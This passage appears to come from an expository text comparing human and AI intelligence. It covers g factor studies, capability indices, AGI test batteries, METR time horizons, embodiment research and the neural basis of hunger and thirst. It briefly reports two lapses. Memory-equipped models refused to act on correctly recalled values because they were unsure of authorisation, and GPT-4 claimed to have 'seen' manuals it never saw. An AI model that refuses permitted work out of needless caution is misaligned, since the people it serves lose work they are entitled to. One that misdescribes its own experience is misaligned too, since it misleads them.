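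But GPT-2 and the people probably did not use the story in the same way. GPT-2's guesses agreed best with people's when its input contained the full text of about 100 words of context. The people saw only ten words at a time and had to rely on memory for the rest, and people usually remember the gist of a story better than its exact words.

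## How general each is: test batteries and performance in use

Guessing the next word of a story is one task, so a person and a model can both be good at it and still differ greatly in the range of things they can do. Psychologists have used batteries of mental tests to study human abilities for more than a century, and AI researchers now apply both the tests and the statistics behind them to language models.

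### What g describes

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He attributed this to a single factor, g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations and test batteries. One factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Versions of g from independently designed batteries correlate above 0.95 with one another, and g strongly predicts education, job performance and health.

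Suppose a thousand people take four tests, and their scores have these (invented) correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would produce such a table. Here one is enough. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the hidden factor. If the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For vocabulary and arithmetic it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading gives the share of the variation on that test that goes with the factor:

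(0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.25) ÷ 4 ≈ 44%

Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. For the same table, that sum captures 57% of the variation, so percentages from different methods are only roughly comparable.

g describes how people differ from one another, and it doesn't measure how many things any one person can do. Suppose a shop tests its pocket calculators on addition, multiplication and square roots. If the better-made calculators do better on all three, the calculators have a strong g, though none of them can do anything except arithmetic. A thousand identical copies of one gifted woman would have no g at all, because their scores would not differ, but each would be as versatile as the original.

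Researchers also disagree about what produces g in people. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and others have suggested fast processing or a particular brain network. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that every test draws on many small, unrelated processes. Suppose a brain has 200 such processes and each test uses 100, picked at random. Two tests will share about 50, and their scores will correlate at about 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5, although nothing in the brain corresponds to g. On another account, abilities help one another develop. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

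### The common factor among models

The corresponding studies of AI use models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks in 2023 and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores better than one. Several other studies have found one dominant factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), attributed 65.6% of the variation on 12 tests to a general factor, although the hierarchy of abilities they had expected did not fit the data. The equivalent figure is 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which also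 allows for two smaller factors. Krakauer's own figure is 90% on five benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five.

These percentages are higher than the usual ones for people, but a common factor can arise among models for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so new models do better than old ones at everything. Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Scale has a similar effect. If three models are trained on 1, 2 and 4 trillion words of the same mixture of law, chemistry and poetry, the third will probably be the best at all three subjects and the first the worst. Their scores across subjects will then correlate strongly, even if each model handles the three subjects in completely separate ways.

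Krakauer tested part of this explanation by removing the effect of release date from every score. The leading component still accounted for 77% of the variation, so release date alone does not explain it. Differences in size and training between models released on the same day could still contribute. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "general achievement" because the factor resembles acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

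Krakauer also argues that the factor is breaking up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm the change. The correlations that remain after he removes the common factor average −0.24, which he takes as further evidence of specialisation. This evidence is weak because removing a factor that weights five tests about equally leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model. Their correlations will then average about −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25 whether or not the models specialise.

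The same test may also measure different things in people and models. Psychologists often read out a string of digits and ask the person to repeat it. Most adults manage about seven, and the score reflects working memory, which people need for reasoning. A language model can copy out a much longer string because the digits stay in its input, so its score reveals little about its reasoning. In people, vocabulary scores correlate with other abilities partly because some people work out what a new word means faster than others who hear similar conversations. A model's vocabulary depends heavily on how much text its developers trained it on. So even if people and models both have a g, it need not reflect the same thing in both.

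### One scale for many benchmarks

A common factor is still useful for tracking progress. Models eventually score near 100% on each benchmark and researchers move on to harder ones, so old and new models often have few tests in common. Epoch AI links them through its Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

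expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 10 points below should score 12%. Fitting all the known scores together puts every model on one scale, even two that were never scored on the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

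GPT-5, from August 2025, scores exactly 150 because it helps define the scale. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June. GPT-5.5 Pro's uncertainty range is about 159 to 165, so the order of the two is uncertain. The scores are unrelated to IQ scores, despite looking similar, because IQ sets the average person at 100 while the index takes its units from models. The index also reduces each model to one number, which hides any unevenness in its abilities.

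### A human test battery for models

Measuring breadth requires a list of abilities and a standard for each. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a theory of human intelligence that places general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), their test battery leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16 broad abilities.

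Each of the ten areas is worth 10 points:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
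| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each area combines several narrower tests. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, but only half marks for discovering rules and none for adapting when the rules were unstated. The tests of long-term memory storage require recalling details such as the plot of a film from last weekend or an address mentioned earlier in the day, and neither model earned any points on them. Both also received none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

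Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers use a model's strengths to cover such weaknesses, and they call these workarounds "capability contortions." A search engine can make up for unreliable recall, and a long context window can stand in for long-term memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a long context will be enough for work that builds up over weeks.

As in the bookkeeping example, the zero for memory storage depends on whether a memory store counts as part of the model. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested newer models on tasks that required information from earlier sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed none of them without a memory store. The researchers had checked that the answers could not be obtained any other way, so a person without the information would have failed too. In a small follow-up test, models with a memory store sometimes recalled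 the right value but refused to act on it because they could not tell whether anyone had authorised it. A test that counts only completed tasks would score these refusals as memory failures.

Adding up the ten areas also lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory is not general, however well it does elsewhere. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a power mean of the scores s₁ to sₙ:

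Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak areas count for more. For two scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean (the limit as p approaches 0) is 30, and the harmonic mean (p = −1) is 18. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point above GPT-5's published total.

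Penalising imbalance makes sense, since people need memory for reasoning and for most jobs. But the exact figure is nearly arbitrary. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, and the result depends heavily on which number is used. Fourati's choice gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, while counting the zero as 1% would give about 39%. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle set before ARC-AGI-3, but there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to agree.

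Weighting the ten areas equally is also a choice. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the testers also decide how to adapt human tests to machines and what memory to allow.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say the total is convenient but could mislead, and recommend reporting all ten scores. On their scale, 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area, so an ordinary graduate would probably score lower. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, also favours a profile of separate scores. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties and proposes testing each with tasks kept out of the models' training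 data.

### Jagged abilities

Researchers call a profile jagged if it combines expert performance on some tasks with failure on others that people find easy. Models with jagged profiles can still show a strong common factor. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a test of knowledge and 1, 2 and 3 on a test of visual memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but all three models are jagged. If every model scores 0 on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on long-term memory storage, the test can't contribute to the factor analysis, because its scores don't vary. Factor analysis can therefore miss the weaknesses that all models share, which matter most for a comparison with people.

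Mathematics is now among AI models' strongest areas. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that the benchmark's makers considered it saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models.

Agents have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and neither model was as strong as Astra. The difference is still plausible, because a FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, whereas a researcher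 also has to decide which experiments are worth doing and when the evidence is good enough. It also fits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that models improve fastest where their answers are easy to check.

How jagged a profile looks depends on whose abilities the tests were designed around. Hendrycks and colleagues chose areas in which an educated adult can do well, so a system with different strengths is bound to look uneven. Most people would look jagged on a battery designed around language models, which might include translating between fifty languages and summarising a novel in a minute.

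### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures longer tasks by how much human working time they require. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks that took from seconds to many hours. They then gave the same tasks to models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

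chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Because task length is measured by how long a person takes, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. In the 2025 results, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 2 hours. If the same curve held at higher reliability, its 99% horizon would be 3 minutes. Whether a model can be said to do a day's work therefore depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

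The 50% horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot measure such long horizons reliably.

METR also has few human attempts at the longest tasks, because timing skilled people on work that takes days is expensive, and it estimates the time for some of these tasks. The people it times are usually new to the project. In one comparison in the 2025 paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the people who regularly maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take an experienced maintainer between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. Comparing the model with a newcomer is fair, since the model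 is also new to the project, but the result is weaker evidence of whether the model could replace the maintainer. A horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't apply to nursing or teaching.

### The dispute over human generality

Most of these comparisons use people as the standard of generality, which LeCun thinks is a mistake. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a December 2025 podcast in which he said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He argued that people play chess badly compared with machines, for example, because they cannot remember and search enough lines of play.

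Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he regards the brain as approximating a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. In his view, the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

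Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that real brains have limited time, memory and attention. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but argue that even if so, people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

A rough count supports them. Sixty yes-or-no inputs have 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, or about 10¹⁸. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for each combination takes about 10¹⁸ bits to write out in full, and there are about 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ such rules. Even on the high estimate given earlier, a brain stores only about 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, so it could represent only a tiny fraction of the possible rules.

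But nearly all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. Legg and Hutter's formula would give them almost no weight, because no short program describes them. Hassabis's argument has a similar weakness. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, so being one doesn't explain why a person is more general than a laptop.

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, is not objectively good at chess, since it is easy to write a program that beats him. But this only compares him with machines instead of other people. Chess shows that people can learn a game evolution never prepared them for, which supports Hassabis, and that they play it much worse than machines do, which supports LeCun. The two disagree partly because Hassabis is talking about the range of things people can learn and LeCun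 about how well they do them.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging AI systems by how quickly they learn important new tasks, including some that people cannot do, instead of making generality the goal. People would still do well by that standard, because one person can train as a nurse, a plumber or a pilot.

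## What bodies and senses contribute: natural experiments and robots

Nurses, plumbers and pilots all work with their senses and hands, which a text-only model lacks. How much this matters depends on what a body contributes to thinking. People might need a body to acquire concepts such as "red" or "heavy". Words might have no meaning for a system without a body. Or a system might need a body only for physical work, and think just as well without it.

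In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body. They point out that all the agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. This is weak evidence by itself, because those agents are also all made of living cells, so the same reasoning would rule out every machine, including robots. Studying people who lack a sense from birth is a better test.

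### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with sighted adults. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. The researchers correlated how often each group put the same two animals together.

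| Sorting by | Blind group and sighted group | One blind person and the sighted group | One sighted person and the other sighted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The difference between individual blind and sighted people was large for colour, but small enough to be chance for shape. Only sighted people made piles of white, pink or grey animals. When participants ranked animals by size, the average orders of the two groups were almost identical, but individual blind people made fewer distinctions. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes, for example, that both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people ranked bears above cows.

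Kim and colleagues doubt that blind people learn what animals look like from descriptions. Colour was the easiest of the three features for sighted people to put into words, yet blind and sighted people differed most on it. The researchers propose that blind people infer an animal's appearance from its kind. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black.

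Two replies defended language as the source. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of conversation-like text and found that people rarely mention an animal's usual colour. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour mentioned most often was an unusual one, as in "white elephant". Blind people could therefore be learning from descriptions that seldom contain the right colour. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, used programs that learn only which words occur near which others. These programs partly reproduced the judgements of blind and sighted people without any mechanism for explicit inference. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied that a learner gets more from text by making inferences, for example from the fur of lions to the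 fur of bears.

Both sides of the dispute over how blind people use language accept that blind people learn a great deal about appearance without seeing it. This counts against the view that a concept requires the sense we normally use to acquire it. It doesn't show that a learner could acquire concepts with no senses at all, because blind people can stroke a dog, hear it bark and walk around it. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people used gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but about as often for objects that both groups handle.

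In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. Colour helps half of the objects do their job, as in a fairy-tale book, and is irrelevant or distracting in the others, such as an instruction manual. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Individual blind people's answers correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, and GPT-4's answers correlated with those of individual people, blind or sighted, at about 0.5.

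The researchers also compared the two objects in each matched pair, such as the fairy-tale book and the manual. GPT-4's answers about these differences agreed with blind people's (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people's (0.23), as we might expect if GPT-4 and blind people shared a source of knowledge. But blind people's answers also agreed with sighted people's (0.51), so blind people probably get something from language or their other senses that GPT-4 missed. GPT-4 justified its answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", although it had never seen one.

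### Sensory knowledge in language models

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,400 words. People had rated how pleasant or exciting each word is, and how much they experience the thing through each sense and through actions with each part of the body. The researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini on images too.

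| Features | Text-only models matched people | Models also trained on images matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (such as pleasantness) | 6 of 14 comparisons | 10 of 14 |
| Sensory (such as smell) | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Motor (such as use of the hands) | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six sensory and motor matches, and Gemini had none. GPT-4 was a better model than GPT-3.5 overall, so images may not explain all of its improvement. However, the improvement was largest on features that people associate with sight. Differences in how visual the features were accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. A general improvement would not obviously produce that pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that motor knowledge lags because people seldom describe their movements, or because such knowledge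 depends more on having a body.

These models date from 2023, but later work shows that access to images does not guarantee human-like ratings. GPT-4o-mini can take images as input, yet its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with human ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained it further on human ratings of other words. Its ratings then correlated with human ratings at above 0.8 on 7 of 11 sensory and motor features. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its ratings of English words, and training on sensory ratings alone improved its ratings of movement. But its ratings hardly improved when the researchers trained it on the same kind of knowledge as questions and answers, so it seems to have learned more about how to rate words than about what sensations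 are like.

How closely models agree with people also depends on how researchers ask. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models abstract words such as "justice" and asked what came to mind. People often mention feelings and inner states, while the models gave more words that are merely associated with the original word. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared the mix for each word. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. When the researchers asked models to rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, touch and so on, the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models did better on the ratings but not on the open question.

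The models evidently have much of this knowledge but do not use it as people do. One possible reason is that they lack bodies. Another is that developers train assistants to give informative answers, so a model asked about "justice" may list courts and laws, while a person might remember being cheated at cards. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people, which fits either explanation.

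*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reaches the more favourable conclusion that predicting language is enough to produce human-like concepts. It uses a different test, in which the model is given a description and has to supply the matching word. This is compatible with the weaker results on the senses, because finding the right word depends mostly on how concepts relate to one another, which text records well. A model can match "sour yellow fruit" to "lemon" and still be wrong about how much people use their mouths to experience one.

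### Learning by moving

To learn to judge depth by sight, an animal may need to control what it sees through its own movement. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked freely, which turned the carousel and carried the other around in a small gondola. Both had nearly the same visual experience, but only the first produced it by walking. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

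Hein and colleagues later tested whether the passive kittens had failed just because they were timid or inactive. They let each kitten use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens passed the test with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other. This is good evidence that a kitten learns to guide its steps by connecting what it sees with how it moves.

But walking may not be essential. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues found that passive kittens learned to judge depth if they had toy cars to watch or could start their own cart by lifting their heads. Attention, or some control over events, may have been enough. Experiments in human adults have also had mixed results. Held's team found that people wearing prisms, which shift the visual scene sideways, adapted if they walked but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Several other laboratories found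 that people adapted without active movement.

Pretraining resembles the passive kitten's ride because the model doesn't choose the text it receives. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 is more like the active kitten because it chooses moves and sees their results. The comparison is limited, though, because the kittens had to learn to place their feet, and failing at that doesn't prove they had no concept of depth.

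People can also understand actions they have never performed. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported in 2016 that people born with missing or very short arms could recognise and predict other people's arm and hand movements as well as anyone else. They had moved other parts of their bodies all their lives, so this is evidence that understanding an action doesn't require the matching limb, but weaker evidence that it doesn't require a body at all.

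### Whether words can have meaning without a body

Even a model that rated every word as people do might not understand any of them. In 1990, Stevan Harnad called this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. The learner lacks grounding, which is a connection between symbols and the things they stand for.

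Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of symbols to things a system can recognise through its senses, then build the rest by combining them. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "a horse with stripes". This would explain why blind people learn so much from language, since they already have many words linked to touch, sound and movement. A text-only model has no such basic set. Trott observes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that such a model comes close to Harnad's original puzzle, because it defines words by the other words that occur with them. In *Language writ large*, Harnad still holds that models like ChatGPT have no grounding in the senses, and suggests that constraints built into language itself might explain why they do so well.

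Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argued in 2024 that understanding comes from acting, so cameras alone would not solve the problem. Someone who understands "cup" can predict what will happen if they lift it, tip it or drop it, and has tested such predictions since infancy. On this view, living things first learn to control their surroundings and satisfy their bodily needs, and words attach to that knowledge later. A model that predicts sentences about cups has never been able to act on a cup and learn from the result.

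This argument is stronger against models that have only been pretrained than against agents. A coding agent changes a program, runs it and checks whether the error is gone. If testing predictions by acting gives words meaning, then "bug" may have meaning for such an agent even if "cup" does not.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could in principle still think about mathematics or logic. If so, the lack of senses doesn't by itself prove that a language model doesn't think. The conclusion is limited, because such a being might still not understand physical objects such as lemons.

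In a 2023 paper on what they call the vector grounding problem, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish several kinds of grounding and argue that the important one is reference, which makes a word or an internal state about a particular thing. In their view, reference requires a causal connection to the thing and a history in which the state was selected because it carries information about that thing. Text provides a connection, because many people who wrote about Paris had been there. Training on human judgements can provide the selection when it rewards a model for getting facts about Paris right. On this account, a model doesn't need a body to refer to things, and attaching a camera or robot arm would not guarantee that it does.

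People can refer to Napoleon and to electrons without having perceived either, so it is plausible that words can refer to things through other people's reports. Harnad's supporters can answer that people understand those reports through words grounded in their own perception. The disagreement is about what meaning is, and better test scores are unlikely to settle it. Wu and colleagues' model came much closer to human ratings without any new contact with flowers or food, so matching people on such ratings is poor evidence of grounding.

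*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) proposes setting that disagreement aside, since informed people also disagree about how much grounding contributes to meaning in humans. It asks whether ungrounded models are bad at explaining human behaviour where grounding should matter most. By that standard, the results on sensory and motor features count against text-only models much more than the results on pleasantness and excitement do.

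### Moravec's paradox and household robots

Clearing a table requires a body and is surprisingly hard for machines. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Walking feels easy to us because we don't notice the difficult processing it requires.

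The age of an ability can't be the whole explanation. Sight is far older than humanity, yet networks learned to recognise objects in photographs once they had millions of labelled examples. A shortage of data probably matters as much. The internet contains trillions of words, but hardly any records of how hard people press with their fingers when they button a shirt.

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction as input and produces movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on text and images, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. An early example, Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), succeeded in 62% of trials with objects, backgrounds or surroundings that were not in its robot training. Its predecessor, which lacked the large-scale training on web text and images, succeeded in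 32%. Knowledge acquired without a body can therefore help a robot a good deal.

In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that were not in the model's training data. A robot running the model put dishes in a sink, clothes in a basket and objects in drawers. The training data included about 400 hours of work by mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. With that many training homes, the model did almost as well as one trained in the test home. The company gave partial credit for steps completed in each task, which is more lenient than counting only finished tasks. The robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

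Robots' success rates depend heavily on training for the particular task. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported an average of 79% for Gemini Robotics on long tasks such as packing a lunch box, after training on thousands of demonstrations of each. In that year's BEHAVIOR challenge, which covered 50 household tasks in simulation, the winning entry scored 26%, even with credit for partly completed tasks. In January 2026 the company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes without human help, but one successful run doesn't show how often the robot fails.

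A robot's body can limit its performance, as can its model. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried 1X's household robot NEO while a person controlled it remotely. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A human was making the decisions, so the delay came from the robot's hardware and controls. A robot's low score therefore doesn't directly measure its model's intelligence.

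### Stephen Hawking and the disembodied alien

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that current models already have general intelligence, and they reject the claim that it requires a body. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Daily Nous, they say that we would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They conclude that motor abilities are separate from general intelligence, and that critics treat the lack of a body as an objection only when judging AI.

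Hawking's case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of most movement. It is weak evidence about how people acquire intelligence, because he could move normally as a child and was diagnosed with motor neurone disease at 21. He could also still see, hear and feel. The alien has no known history, so readers can imagine that it once had a body or learned about the world in some other way.

Will Conner, who posted the quotation, objects that defenders of embodiment care about feedback from an environment, not human bodies in particular. Fellous and colleagues' definition of embodiment fits this reading, since a simulated system can count as embodied if it can sense its surroundings and act on them. If feedback is what matters, models can get some of it without a physical body. A language model that only answers questions gets little, while a coding or game-playing agent gets a lot.

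The commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Another reader, Daniel Story, counts motor control among people's core cognitive abilities, so by that definition the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. He also finds it odd that the commentary accuses critics of taking humans as the standard when its own definition does the same.

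Chen and his colleagues could answer that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, or that moving a hand isn't a cognitive task. The second answer works for some jobs. If a model guides someone through unblocking a sink over a video call, the model diagnoses the problem while the person does the physical work. Folding a shirt is harder to divide this way, because much of the skill is in adjusting the fingers as the cloth slips, and nobody could describe those adjustments fast enough to guide another person's hands.

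## Where goals come from: evolved drives and training objectives

People usually fold a shirt for a reason, such as wanting to look tidy at work, and such reasons come, often indirectly, from innate drives that evolution built into the brain. A robot folds a shirt because its developers trained it to and somebody told it to start. An artificial network has no innate drives, and the nearest equivalent is its training objective, which is the error that training reduces or the reward that it increases.

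### Hunger, thirst and warmth

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, contains AgRP neurons, which become more active when the body is short of energy and make an animal eat. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, altered these neurons in mice so that light would make them fire. After the mice had eaten as much as they liked, the researchers switched the neurons on for an hour with no food present, then turned the light off and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after a night without food. They did so on the first trial, so they had not learned the response. Stimulated mice also worked for food, averaging 223 presses on a lever that delivered it and 28 on a lever that did nothing.

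AgRP neurons normally become much less active within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, before it takes a bite. The experiment suggests that they can still cause eating because their earlier activity has a lasting effect elsewhere in the brain, which makes food more rewarding for tens of minutes.

Thirst starts in the subfornical organ, which lies outside the hypothalamus but sends signals to it. When Chen and colleagues stimulated neurons there, mice that were not thirsty licked a water spout 508 times, compared with 3 times for unstimulated mice. Stimulation that ended before the water arrived had no effect. *TMEM63B channel is the osmosensor required for thirst drive of interoceptive neurons* reports that silencing a group of these neurons stopped dehydrated mice from drinking.

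Other neurons, in the preoptic part of the hypothalamus, help control body temperature. In *A temperature-regulated circuit for feeding behavior*, stimulating one group of these neurons made mice produce less heat and lose more through their tails. The mice also built nests, which they do to keep warm, and ate 89% less. According to *Altered thermal preference by preoptic estrogen receptor alpha neurons in postpartum females*, extra heat is rewarding to a cool animal and unpleasant to a hot one.

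These experiments are strong evidence that inborn circuits can create a motive, because researchers switched the motive on and off directly. Researchers are less sure how the motive then turns into behaviour, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* acknowledges that it is still hard to trace the whole path from thirst to a mouse licking a spout.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

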